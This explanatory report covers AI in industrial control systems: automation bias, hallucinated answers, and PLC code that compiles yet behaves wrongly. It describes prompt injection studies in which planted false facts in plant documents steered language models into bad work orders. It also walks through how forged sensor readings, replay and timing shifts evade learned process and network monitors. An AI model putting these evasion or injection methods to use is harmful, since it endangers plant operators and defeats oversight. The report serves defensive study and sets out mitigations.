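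Reichenbach and colleagues found that one wrong diagnosis early in the session sharply reduced trust in the aid, and trust was still below the other group's level after ten more correct diagnoses. This distrust was useful in the experiment because the distrustful group checked slightly more of the readings it needed (97.4% versus 92.0%). But when faults are rare, most warnings in a plant can be false even if the detector is accurate, and the same distrust may then lead a crew to dismiss a correct warning.

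It is hard to choose a threshold for maintenance warnings. If an inspection costs $5,000 and would prevent a breakdown that costs $200,000, it is worth doing whenever the chance of failure is above 2.5%. A plant could accept 39 false warnings for every correct one and still break even. However, after inspecting that many healthy machines, a crew may start ignoring warnings, including the correct ones.

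Alarm ranking is meant to reduce this work for operators, but they can easily overlook its mistakes. If 120 alarms arrive in ten minutes, an operator has five seconds for each. An operator who can deal with only 20 won't reach an important alarm that the model ranked 21st. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a similar hypothetical case in a hospital, where a dashboard misses a slow rise in a patient's heart rate and labels the patient low-risk, and the person on duty moves on to other patients.

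Evidence on lost manual skill is less direct. In Manzey's experiment, participants with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual control. The experiment was short, so this is better evidence of losing track of the process than of skills fading over years. In an earlier study, by contrast, people managed better after a complete failure if their aid had acted automatically unless they vetoed it, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret. Regular periods of manual operation are still a sensible precaution, because an operator who cannot run the process by hand cannot realistically reject the model's output.

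### Invented answers and planted text

A language model produces a likely continuation of the text it receives, and this process doesn't check the answer against the plant. If an operator asks for the maximum pressure of a pump and the manual isn't among the documents supplied, the model may give a figure that is typical of similar pumps but wrong for this one. Requiring the model to link to the relevant page makes such answers easier to check, although the model can also misread a page.

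Because AI such as language models can invent answers, CISA and its partners state that it "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The benefits measured in control-room experiments don't contradict this, because they came from diagnostic aids that covered a limited set of faults and gave advice people could check, not from language models with authority over safety.

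Language models may also make wrong advice more convincing. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) argues that a fluent recommendation makes people less inclined to work out an alternative. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this kind of effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Prompt injection is a form of evasion in which an attacker hides instructions or false statements in text that a language model will read. It works because the model receives its instructions and source material as one stream of text and has no reliable way to separate them. Logs are an obvious place to hide such text because they record what outsiders did and can contain words that outsiders chose. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested an older, small model on security logs and found that direct commands to ignore earlier instructions were ineffective, and that summaries were much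 easier to manipulate than classifications.

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested prompt injection against models working with industrial documents. The tasks included drafting maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes, and writing quality reports and hazard summaries. Across 3,000 trials with five models, 65.1% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 73.2% when the planted text was added to the end of the user's request and 57.0% when it was in a source document, which is the more likely route in a plant.

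The average attack success rate depends heavily on which models were tested. Three were small open models from 2024 or earlier, with rates between 84% and 90%. The rate was 55.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.7% for a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that the paper identifies inconsistently. A plant using a current, well-defended model would probably see a rate much lower than the average.

Success also depended on the type of attack. Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded in 97% of the work-order trials, and in 45% of all trials with the Claude model, which resisted nearly every other type. Watson and colleagues suggest this is because a false correction looks like an ordinary request to update a document. Even a model that has learned to refuse suspicious commands cannot tell from the text alone whether a bearing's temperature was really 60 °C.

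If a model bases a work order on a bearing temperature that differs from the 95 °C in the historian for the same bearing and time, a simple program can flag the mismatch before anyone acts on the order. Engineers can also prevent a model that reads logs or outside documents from writing set points, so that a successful prompt injection produces a bad document rather than a bad command.

### Generated PLC code that compiles but does the wrong thing

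A language model can also affect the process through the code it drafts for a PLC. This code can compile and still fail to do what the process needs, because a compiler checks only that a program follows the rules of the programming language.

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether code written by language models compiles and behaves correctly, using 301 tasks in Structured Text, a common PLC language. They ran each generated program alongside a reference program and compared every output after every scan (one PLC control cycle). Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84.0% of attempts compiled but only 72.1% behaved correctly. When the models wrote code directly, 87% of programs were correct for tasks with reference programs of up to 20 lines, but only 49% were correct for those over 80 lines.

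One generated program was supposed to shift values along four outputs, one place at a time. It copied the values in the wrong order, so a new value spread to all four outputs at once. If the outputs had held four valves open, all four would have closed when only one should have. A reset two scans later corrected the outputs, so a test of only the final state would have passed the program. In a sample of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final scan missed 98.

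In one workflow, using compiler feedback to repair programs raised the share that compiled from 84.9% to 90.5%, but the share that behaved correctly stayed at about 74%. Chen and colleagues' own method generates five candidate programs and chooses among them using tests that the model also writes. It raised the correct share to 83.3%, but 11.6% of attempts still compiled without behaving correctly.

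Even a program that matches a reference may fail when equipment responds slowly. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore connects generated programs to a simulated plant. In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time, and then raises the lift. If the gripper takes longer than usual, the lift rises without the part. A correct program would wait for evidence that the gripper is holding the part before raising the lift.

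Programs written by GPT-5.5 completed 84.0% of the easy cases, which involve a single function, but only 24.5% of the hard cases, in which separate jobs share equipment. Among the hard cases that ran, 65% of those in the motion-control group and 32% of those in the material-handling group broke safety rules. A preliminary check of format and of inputs and outputs screened out few bad programs. Of the GPT-5.5 cases that passed it, 37.3% failed the task, broke a safety rule, or both.

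More thorough automatic checks gave mixed results. *SemaPLC* (2026) releases code only after compilation, property checks and test runs. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4o, it accepted 75 programs, six of which failed their test, and rejected 42 that passed. On PLCWorld's hard motion-control tasks, SemaPLC completed 12.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for GPT-5.5 alone, and broke safety rules in more cases.

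When the same model writes a program and its checks, both can also contain the same mistake. In the Agents4PLC workflow, a generated program passed its generated checks but could never hand over a part. Both the code and the checks required the gripper to hold the part until the receiver was confirmed to have it, but in the simulated plant the gripper had to let go first. An engineer who writes the requirements separately is more likely to catch such a mistake.

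Both benchmarks show that successful compilation is far from enough reason to install a program, but neither shows how often generated code would fail in a real plant. Half of Chen and colleagues' reference programs have 29 lines or fewer, and nobody has compared PLCWorld's simulated equipment with measurements from real machines.

### When can a person usefully check?

A person can prevent harm only if there is time to check the advice and correct the process. If *n* recommendations arrive together, each takes time *c* to check, and a correction takes time *a* to work, review requires

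*nc* + *a* < *T*,

where *T* is the time until harm occurs. In the Berlin simulation, checking a diagnosis took two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds after a click. If an operator used all ten seconds, a check would take 20 to 40 seconds. The table applies these figures to several situations. The 30 days come from the agencies' generator example and the 15 minutes from the interval between manual adjustments at Yokkaichi; the other numbers are illustrative.

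| Advice | Time available | Time to check | Can a person review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that a generator will fail | 30 days | Two days for an inspection | Yes, if the repair fits in the remaining time |
| One valve setting for a slow process | 15 minutes | 40 seconds | Yes |
| Ten fault diagnoses while a tank fills | 5 minutes until overflow | 400 seconds | No |
| New set points for 40 controllers | 5 minutes until the next set | 800 seconds | No, unless software checks most of them |

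In the third case, the operator could check seven diagnoses before the tank overflowed, leaving almost no time to act on them. An operator under that pressure will probably confirm some without checking, so a rule requiring human approval would provide little protection. For less urgent advice, CISA and its partners suggest putting recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes.

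Software can reduce the number of items that need the operator's attention. In Abbas and colleagues' design, a second model, built from expert knowledge, calculates an acceptable range for each control value. The operator sees the learned model's exact recommendation only if it falls inside that range, and otherwise sees just the range and the procedure. This catches large errors unless both models rely on the same faulty sensor.

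Besides time, reviewers need information that doesn't come from the model and practice with cases in which the model is wrong. The students had time to look at all the right readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis. A plant can test whether its operators have both by occasionally inserting wrong recommendations during simulator training and counting how many they reject.

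## Can false sensor readings hide an attack from a learned process monitor?

In published tests, forged sensor readings have hidden attacks from most of the learned process monitors that researchers tried. Operators and advisory models at the supervisory levels get most of their information about the process from sensor readings, and a process monitor checks whether those readings are consistent with one another. An attacker who wants to do lasting damage therefore has a reason to forge some of them. How easily an attacker could hide an attack this way in a working plant depends on how many readings the attacker controls and whether the controllers also receive the forged readings.

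### How a reconstruction detector works

Recordings of attacks are scarce, so many process monitors learn only from normal operation. A reconstruction detector usually contains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. It accurately reproduces readings like those in its training data but does badly on unfamiliar ones. At the SWaT tank, for example, it would learn that the level rises when the inlet valve is open and the pump is off. If the readings show an open valve, a stopped pump and a falling level, the reproduced level will differ noticeably from the reported one.

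Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector of this kind. If *x*ᵢ is the current reading of sensor *i*, *x̂*ᵢ is the network's reproduction of it and there are *n* sensors, the detector's score is

*s* = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)².

The detector raises an alarm when *s* exceeds a threshold θ. Its designers set θ so that 99.5% of the scores on the training data fell below it, and they averaged the score over several time steps to reduce false alarms. Because *s* is also an average over sensors, one bad reading raises it less in a plant with more sensors. With 82 sensors, an error in only one reading has to be about nine times as large to trigger the alarm as an error that appears equally in every reading.

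Other detectors predict the next reading from earlier ones. The difference between the prediction and the reading that arrives is the residual, *r*. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (2019), Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues add up the residuals over time:

*C*ₜ = *C*ₜ₋₁ + max(0, *r*ₜ − μ − σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the residuals in normal running. A second sum does the same for negative residuals, and the detector raises an alarm if either sum passes its limit. This catches a small error that persists, which a test of each residual by itself would miss.

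### Evasion as a constrained problem

Suppose an attacker has disturbed the process and the true readings *x* would set off the alarm. The attacker needs changes δ that meet four conditions at every time step *t*:

- the score stays low enough: *s*(*x*ₜ + δₜ) ≤ θ
- δ is zero for every sensor outside the attacker's control
- every forged reading lies within the range that its sensor can report
- δ changes only slightly from one step to the next, so that no reading jumps

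The second condition causes most of the difficulty. If the attacker controls only the level reading and holds it at a normal value, the flow readings still show water entering the tank. The attacker also cannot take back a reading already sent. If the detector predicts the next reading from earlier ones, each forged reading changes the next prediction, so the value the attacker has to match keeps changing.

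Where the attacker alters the readings also matters. If the attacker alters them between the PLC and the monitor, the PLC still receives the true readings. The attacker then has to do the damage another way, such as by sending commands directly to a pump, and the false readings only have to look normal to the monitor. If the attacker alters them between the sensor and the PLC, the same false readings have to cause the PLC to act wrongly and still look normal to the monitor. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes a plant where the attacker could only alter readings between the sensors and the PLC, because the sensors are spread over a large area and the PLC is in a guarded building.

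The second case is much harder for the attacker. In their later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Zizzo and colleagues mention an earlier study of this case that found no effective attack, even though the attacker had full knowledge of an autoencoder detector and of all future readings. The successful attacks described below mostly involve forged readings that only the monitor receives.

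### How much the attacker has to know

An attacker with full knowledge has the model's parameters and threshold, and perhaps a model of the process. An attacker with partial knowledge might know the training data but not the finished model, or might see only whether an alarm goes off. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector has to work from recorded plant traffic.

Zizzo and colleagues assumed an attacker near the top of this range, who knew the detector completely and could predict everything about the process except random sensor noise. Their detector was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. They tested it on the SWaT attacks, counting two back-to-back pairs as single attacks, which left 34. When the detector monitored 12 continuous sensors, it caught 24 attacks, and the team then hid 23 of those by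 forging 2.87 sensors on average. When it monitored 26 sensors and actuators, it caught 29, and the team hid 27 of those by forging 3.74 on average.

The attacker had to forge an average of 1.4 sensors for attacks that showed up on fewer than six of the 12 continuous sensors, and 5.63 for the rest. For one attack that drained a tank, a single forged level reading removed the alarms on four sensors. All three failures came from sensor noise that the attacker could not predict.

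An attacker who knew the detector's design and training data but not its exact parameters would have hidden fewer attacks, though still more than half. When the team trained a second detector with the same design and data, 18 of the 23 forgeries for continuous sensors still worked, as did 15 of the 27 for the larger set.

Erba and colleagues compared an attacker who had full knowledge of the detector with one who had none. They used BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 readings, and 82 readings from WADI, a working water-distribution testbed in Singapore. The fully informed attacker repeatedly adjusted whichever reading the detector reproduced worst. The uninformed attacker trained a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and used it to make abnormal readings look normal.

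When the attacker could change every reading, both methods cut the detector's recall on BATADAL from 0.60 to 0.14. On WADI, recall fell from 0.68 to 0.07 when the attacker had full knowledge and to 0.31 when the attacker had none. A fully informed attacker who forged only four of WADI's 82 readings still reduced recall to 0.12. An uninformed attacker with only about 16 hours of normal WADI readings reduced it to 0.24. This is lower than the 0.31 reached with the full recording, which suggests that these figures vary by several points between training runs.

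The simplest forgery is a replay, in which the attacker sends readings recorded on a normal day. Replaying every sensor reduced the monitor's recall to 0 on BATADAL and 0.07 on WADI. Replaying only some sensors on BATADAL usually caused more alarms than no forgery, because the old readings conflicted with the true ones. Replay worked there only when it covered at least 40 of the 43 sensors. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when it covers less than about 95% of the readings. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), which studies evasion by changing the timing of messages rather than their content, repeats this figure.

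The 95% limit does not always apply. On WADI, replaying three or more well-chosen readings lowered recall. Even on BATADAL, replaying the readings of a single PLC cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36. Zizzo and colleagues found that replay needed an average of 10.26 of the 26 sensors and actuators, far more than their own method needed but far less than 95%.

### Forgeries that ignore the physics

In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) asked whether an attacker needs to imitate the process. Besides replay, they tried holding each sensor's reading at its long-run average and replacing the readings with random values of the same mean and spread. A working plant would produce neither pattern. They tested four detectors, none of which used deep learning.

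| Detector | Recall without forgery | Recall with readings held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the pattern of one SWaT tank level | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Checks invariants found automatically in BATADAL data | 0.47 | 0.0005 |
| Predicts one BATADAL pressure reading and sums the residuals | 0.28 | 0 |
| Classifies three simulated SWaT readings together with their values 100 steps later | 1.00 | 1.00 |

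Freezing the readings defeated the detector based on invariants, which is the most surprising result because frozen readings should break physical rules. Many of the detector's rules applied only when something happened, such as a pump starting. When every reading was frozen, no such event appeared in the data, so the detector had no rule to check. Freezing four of the 43 readings was enough to reduce its recall to 0.014.

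The fourth detector is a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between normal and abnormal examples. It also resisted random values, but a replay of all three readings defeated it. Erba and Tippenhauer tested altered versions to find out why it resisted. Without the later readings, constant values evaded it completely. With only one sensor and its later value, all three forgeries evaded it completely. The protection therefore came from comparing sensors with each other and over time. It did not depend on training with attack examples, since a version trained only on normal data still resisted.

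These comparisons have limits. The detector that resisted worked on three simulated readings, and an attack spread over a whole plant might exploit gaps that don't exist with only three. Erba and Tippenhauer also had to rebuild two of the detectors from their descriptions, and could not reproduce the published SWaT results for the invariant-based one. The pressure detector missed 72% of attack samples even without forged readings to hide the attacks.

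### Fourteen detectors in 2026

*FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, June 2026) tested 14 detectors against the same attacks. Twelve follow designs published between 2017 and 2021, and two are adversarially trained versions of these. Ten used SWaT data and four used BATADAL data.

The assumed attacker controls the links between the sensors and the PLCs, and can change sensor readings but not actuator states. The attacker doesn't know what kind of model the detector uses, but can find out whether a given set of readings raises an alarm. In the most successful attack, the attacker shifts each sensor's readings up or down by a fixed amount, about 1% of the sensor's range, for a whole batch of readings (one minute on SWaT). The attacker shifts sensors that normally rise together in the same direction, and keeps the version that produces the most wrong answers from the detector.

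| Detector | Accuracy, before and after | Recall, before and after | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.997 → 0 | 0.991 → 0 | 0 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.816 → 0 | 0.801 → 0.0001 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.960 → 0.121 | 0.851 → 1 | 0.121 |
| Neural network with filtered inputs | 0.978 → 0.674 | 0.854 → 0.985 | 0.269 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.844 → 0.502 | 0.850 → 0 | 0 |
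| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | 0.844 → 0 | 0.850 → 0 | 0 |
| Decision tree (BATADAL) | 0.683 → 0.002 | 0.508 → 0 | 0 |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained (BATADAL) | 0.671 → 0.263 | 0.592 → 0.371 | 0.054 |

The convolutional network's accuracy of 0 is worse than guessing because the readings were forged both to prevent alarms on attack samples and to cause them on normal samples. The network missed every attack and raised an alarm on every normal sample. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would not cause false alarms, so recall is a better measure of concealment than accuracy. Recall fell to zero or almost zero for ten of the 14 detectors.

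During the attack, the support vector machine raised an alarm on every sample. Its recall rose to 1, but its precision fell to 0.1214, which is the share of attack samples in the data. Ghosh and colleagues single it out as one of two detectors that kept some robustness. The attack hid nothing from it but still made it useless, because operators would have to ignore it or switch it off.

A similar coincidence casts doubt on Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that forgeries transfer poorly between detectors that handle time differently. They base this on forgeries made against a decision tree, which fooled the convolutional network on only 12.14% of samples. But attacks again make up 12.14% of the samples. If the network classified everything as normal, it would be wrong on exactly that share, and the forgeries would have hidden every attack.

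### From a recording to a running plant

In all of these offline tests, the process cannot respond to the forgery. This matters most for *FEVA-ICS*, because its attacker alters readings on their way to the PLC. If a forged tank level passed a limit a little early, the PLC would stop the pump early, and the flows and actuator states would change. The test keeps the recorded values instead, so it cannot show whether the monitor would notice the mismatch.

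Its attacker also has more time than a real one. The attack tries several versions of a complete minute of readings and keeps the best, but in a running plant the attacker has to send the first reading before the last one exists. Each trial could also set off the alarm, which is why Erba and colleagues rule out such queries. An attacker could practise on a copy of the detector instead, but would first have to obtain one. The published algorithm also shifts the readings of every sensor that the user has not marked as protected, which at SWaT would require control of the sensor links of all six PLCs.

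Erba and colleagues came closest to a realistic trial by running their detector on the live WADI testbed, where it checked 62 sensors every ten seconds. They manipulated the actuators in five ways. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when the sensor readings were left unaltered, but none when the readings were forged to hide them, whether the attacker had full knowledge or none. The uninformed attacker's forgeries took about five milliseconds each to compute, fast enough to keep up with the detector's checks. However, the team only simulated intercepting the readings and assumed the attacker could change all of them. The trial shows that the detector would accept forged readings from a running process, but it did not test how hard it would be for an attacker to get into a position to send them.

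A real attacker also has to stop forging readings at some point. In the first test by Zizzo and colleagues, which hid a tank overflow, the error jumped as soon as the true values returned. Erba and Tippenhauer suggest that the attacker could keep forging until the process recovers, but that is difficult if the attack has flooded a room or broken a pump. People may also notice the forgeries, at least crude ones. Erba and Tippenhauer acknowledge that a person could spot theirs, and a level that stays perfectly flat for an hour would look strange on an operator's trend display.

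### Invariants and independent measurements

The most direct defence is to check the readings against a physical invariant that engineers wrote themselves. For example, if a tank has a floor area of one square metre and half a litre more flows in than out each second, the level must rise by 0.5 mm a second. An attacker who forges a steady level breaks this relation unless they also forge a flow reading. An attacker who controls every reading in the relation can still satisfy it. Readings frozen at their averages might even pass, because the average inflow and outflow of a tank are nearly equal.

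Invariants can work without overwhelming operators with false alarms. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes an invariant-based monitor that ran on SWaT during an attack competition, and reports no false alarms in normal operation since then. Sticking valves set off the monitor, which could not distinguish them from an attack. The paper doesn't count these alarms as false, which seems fair because a sticking valve needs attention anyway. However, invariants protect only the parts of the process they cover.

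A second sensor helps only if the attacker cannot forge its readings too. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* states that redundant sensors protect against faults but not against targeted attacks. Two level sensors wired to the same compromised link are worth little more than one, while a level switch on its own cable forces the attacker to compromise a second connection. Zizzo and colleagues' results could help decide where to spend money on extra sensors, because they show which sensors can hide an attack when falsified alone.

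Authentication would stop forgery on the link by letting the receiver check that a reading came from its sensor. Erba and colleagues expect it to prevent their attack there, with some drawbacks for normal operation. Authentication would not help if the attacker had taken over the historian or the computer that runs the detector.

### Filtering and adversarial training

The other detector that Ghosh and colleagues call fairly robust smooths its inputs first. It still caught 98.5% of attack samples, but its false alarms rose from about 0.5% of normal samples to 37%. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that smoothing dampened the forgery, which is plausible because the filter combines 101 successive readings and the forgery can change direction every 60 readings. But smoothing does not remove a constant offset, so an attacker who kept the same shift for ten minutes might well evade the detector. A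 filter of this length also delays the signal by about 50 seconds.

Researchers have also tried adversarial training, the usual defence for soft sensors, on process monitors. If *J*(*x*, *y*) is the error that training normally minimises for an input *x* with correct answer *y*, a common version minimises

½ *J*(*x*, *y*) + ½ *J*(*x* + ε sign(∇ₓ*J*), *y*)

instead. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives the direction in which each reading has to move to increase the error, and ε is the size of the step.

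*FEVA-ICS* tested adversarial training on two detectors, with discouraging results. The naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model, missed every attack with or without the training. Both versions had identical scores on unaltered data to four decimal places, so the training may hardly have changed the model. The decision tree went from catching no attack samples to catching 37% of them, but it also raised an alarm on about three quarters of the normal samples, so its alarms were less likely to be right than alarms raised at random. Both models were poor to begin with, and two cases are too few to dismiss adversarial training.

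A more basic problem with reconstruction detectors is that they learn only from normal data, while adversarial training needs labeled examples. Erba and colleagues argue that the method doesn't apply to these detectors because the defender has no attack samples to alter. A plant could generate some in a simulator, but this would prepare the detector mainly for attacks that the plant's engineers had thought of.

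### Limiting what an undetected attacker can do

Even if a determined attacker can always find a forgery that passes, a plant can still limit how much damage the forgery allows. According to Erba and Tippenhauer, Urbina and colleagues proposed in 2016 that researchers judge detectors by the expected time between false alarms and by how far an undetected attacker can push the process per unit of time. By these measures, tests that accumulate residuals did better than tests that evaluate each residual separately.

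The tank shows why. Suppose the monitor predicts the change in level from honest flow readings, and the attacker forges only the level. Each second's residual is then the amount by which the gap between the reported and the true level grows. A test that allows residuals of up to 0.5 mm lets the gap grow by 0.5 mm every second. If the tank overflows 200 mm above its normal high mark, the attacker needs 400 seconds. A cumulative test might instead subtract an allowance *b* of 0.05 mm from each residual and raise an alarm when the sum passes a limit *h* of 5 mm. After *t* seconds without an alarm, the gap is at most

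*bt* + *h*,

so it takes at least 3,900 seconds, or 65 minutes, to reach 200 mm. An operator who reads a gauge on the tank every half hour would notice the difference in time.

Lower values of *b* and *h* tighten the bound but cause more false alarms, which can help an attacker hide. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarm from hidden attacks, which raise alarms only as often as the detector does in normal operation. If operators are used to dismissing one alarm a day, an attack that keeps alarms at that rate can go unnoticed.

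The bound also depends on the flow readings being genuine. The pressure detector that Erba and Tippenhauer defeated used a cumulative test, but it predicted each reading from the same sensor's past readings. A constant value matched those predictions indefinitely, however much the real pressure changed. Adding up residuals therefore limits the damage only if the prediction uses an input the attacker does not control.

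Even a good bound allows more harm at some moments than at others, since a nearly full tank leaves less time before it overflows than a half-empty one. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) proposes a monitor that warns operators in real time based on how likely a stealthy attack would be to succeed. The monitor can give this warning without detecting an attack, and operators could respond by lowering the level or checking the gauge more often.

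## How dependable is learned intrusion detection on the control network?

Learned network detectors, which examine the messages between devices, are good at catching traffic that a plant's network doesn't normally carry, such as a type of command that none of its devices use. They are much less dependable against an attacker who sends ordinary commands with harmful values.

### From packets to model input

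Devices on a control network exchange packets, short blocks of data labelled with a sender and a receiver. A detector first groups packets into flows. All packets in a flow share the same two addresses, transport protocol and two port numbers, which identify the programs at each end. The detector then cuts each flow into time windows and summarises each window as a list of numbers. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, for example, uses two-second windows and five numbers: the packet count, total bytes, time from first to last packet, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets.

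Suppose a SCADA server polls a PLC every half second, with one request and one reply per poll. A two-second window then contains eight packets. If an intruder adds one command and the PLC replies, the count rises to ten. But if the intruder instead changes the value in an existing command, all five numbers can stay the same.

Many detectors therefore read the commands too. Each message in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, has a numeric function code that tells the device what to do, such as report a measurement or store a new set point. For power grids, *Statistical Methods for Anomaly Detection* similarly adds fields from three industrial protocols to ordinary flow records. *IPAL* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 53 industrial detectors. Those that check the timing or order of messages mostly use the time, the communicating devices and the message type, and often the data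 inside. Few network detectors use packet size or checksums.

### Regular traffic and what disturbs it

Control traffic is regular because programs generate most of it. A PLC might read the same remote values in the same order every cycle and then adjust a set point. A detector can learn this pattern from normal traffic, without examples of attacks.

Wolsing and colleagues rebuilt two detectors that work this way. One learns the average gap between messages of the same type and raises an alarm when a gap is too short or too long. In a test with artificially injected messages, it caught 98.95% of them and raised false alarms on 0.01% of normal messages. The other learns which message normally follows which and raises an alarm at any sequence that was not in its training data.

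Maintenance can cause false alarms because an engineer who connects a laptop to a PLC, loads a new program or starts a pump by hand creates connections, commands and gaps in traffic that may be missing from the training data. *A Machine-Learning Phase Classification Scheme for Anomaly Detection in Signals* (2018) used simulated SCADA traffic in which manual operations caused anomalies that were not intrusions. Including maintenance in the training data would reduce these alarms, but the detector might then accept a new PLC program at any hour. Silencing alarms during planned work would give an attacker a convenient time to act. A safer option is to keep the alarms and mark them with the work order, so that someone can check whether the commands match the planned job.

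### Altered inputs in a 2020 test

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test of evasion against classifiers trained on labelled attacks. The data came from a small power system with two generators, four circuit breakers and four relays that operate the breakers. Of the 128 inputs, 116 were electrical measurements and 12 came from logs, including alerts from Snort, a rule-based network detector. The results therefore apply more to process monitoring than to network traffic.

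The data contained 55,663 attack samples and 22,714 normal ones, so attacks made up 71% of the total. The attack scenarios include short circuits and line maintenance, which also happen without an attacker.

The two best classifiers were J48, a decision tree that sorts samples through a series of simple tests, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many such trees. Anthi and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the data and the inputs but not the classifier. They used a separate neural network to find the inputs that most affected that network's decisions, changed those inputs in the attack samples, and gave the altered samples to the two classifiers.

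The abstract reports that performance fell by 16 percentage points for the random forest and 20 for J48. These losses are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where the random forest's F1 falls only 10 points, from 0.67 on unaltered test data to 0.57 in the worst case. The raw counts are more informative. In the worst cases, the random forest caught 56% of the altered attack samples and J48 caught 45%. The random forest also raised false alarms on 68% of the unaltered normal samples, and J48 on 59%, so both were poor detectors even on unaltered data.

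Anthi and colleagues compare these counts with results for what they call the original test set. That set has 47,026 samples, exactly as many as in the 60% of the data they set aside for training, while the altered test set has 31,351. Some of the apparent loss in detection may therefore come from testing on unfamiliar data rather than from the alterations. Some alterations made attacks easier to detect, and in one case the random forest caught 95% of them.

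As a defence, they added 20% of the most damaging altered samples to the training data. F1 rose to 0.76 for the random forest and 0.80 for J48, which the paper describes as gains of 2 and 11 points. J48's gain seems to be measured from 0.69, its best earlier score on altered inputs, so it doesn't show how much of the worst loss the retraining recovered. The retest also used the same attack method. Another weakness is that the attack edited stored numbers without checking that a real power system could produce them.

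### Packet timing and window boundaries

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* tested a more realistic change, in which attackers alter only the timing of their own packets. Timing affects the detector's input because it determines which time window each packet falls into. Ten packets that arrive within one second may all be counted in one window, or a boundary may split them into two groups of five. A classifier that learned to recognise the larger group may miss the smaller ones, even though the messages are the same.

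The study used 14 attack categories from two datasets. ToN-IoT contains traffic from connected devices and industrial equipment, and the CIC IIoT Dataset 2025 comes from a 40-device testbed that uses industrial protocols such as Modbus. The detectors were a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The table gives the share of previously detected attack windows that escaped detection when packet timing could shift by up to one second.

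| Dataset and attack category | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| CIC 2025, malware | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| CIC 2025, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |

The study tested only flows with at least three packets and dropped two ToN-IoT categories that had too few such flows. A flow also has to span several windows and have packets near the boundaries, so a high packet count alone isn't enough. The CIC denial-of-service attacks met these conditions because they tie up connections with slow traffic rather than a flood.

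The highest figures probably overstate how often the classifiers were fooled. If a change in timing empties a window, the detector has no record to classify, and the study counts this as a success for the attacker. The attack does go unnoticed in that window, but because of how the software prepares the data. Summarising the same flow over windows of several lengths would probably make each window boundary matter less.

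A comparison attack edited the five numbers directly and queried the detector repeatedly. It succeeded more often than the timing change on the ToN-IoT backdoor traffic, but needed 29,120 queries. Across seven categories, it needed between 10 and 328,870 queries in a single run against the random forest. Some of the edited numbers could not have come from real packets. An attacker on a control network would also need a way to see the detector's output, whereas the timing attack needed no queries.

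Larger timing changes were easier to detect. A check that compared packet times with expected times missed 92% of altered backdoor traffic when packet times could shift by up to 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when they could shift by up to one second. This check should suit control networks well, because much of their traffic follows a fixed schedule.

### Flooding operators with false alarms

An attacker may also want the detector to raise too many alarms. Anthi and colleagues include this aim in their classification of attacks, describing it as causing so many errors that the model becomes unusable. Forgeries made one of Ghosh and colleagues' process monitors raise an alarm on every sample. On a network, an attacker might cause this with harmless but unusual traffic, without knowing anything about the model.

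False alarms can create a heavy workload even in normal operation. If a network carries 100 messages a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% produces 864 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take 72 hours of work every day. In *Intrusion Detection Systems in Industrial Control Systems*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list the conflict between high false-alarm rates and industry's low tolerance for faults among the field's core problems.

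If an attacker adds thousands more alarms, operators may start dismissing them or raise the threshold. Either response makes a later attack easier to hide. Software can group alarms by device and cause, so that 1,000 alarms about one laptop appear as a single item. The item should still list each different command, because the laptop may also have sent a harmful one. The flood may also expose the intrusion, because some device has to send the unusual traffic and operators can try to trace it.

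### When a false alarm blocks a connection

If a detector can block traffic, its false alarms also interrupt communication. Suppose it blocks a connection for five minutes after each alarm, and the SCADA server polls the PLC every five seconds. After one false alarm, the operators miss 60 readings. The PLC can usually keep controlling a tank from its own sensor, but during the block the operators cannot see the level or send commands from the control room, such as one to shut the valve. If the PLC needs a measurement from another device over the blocked connection, the control loop also loses its input.

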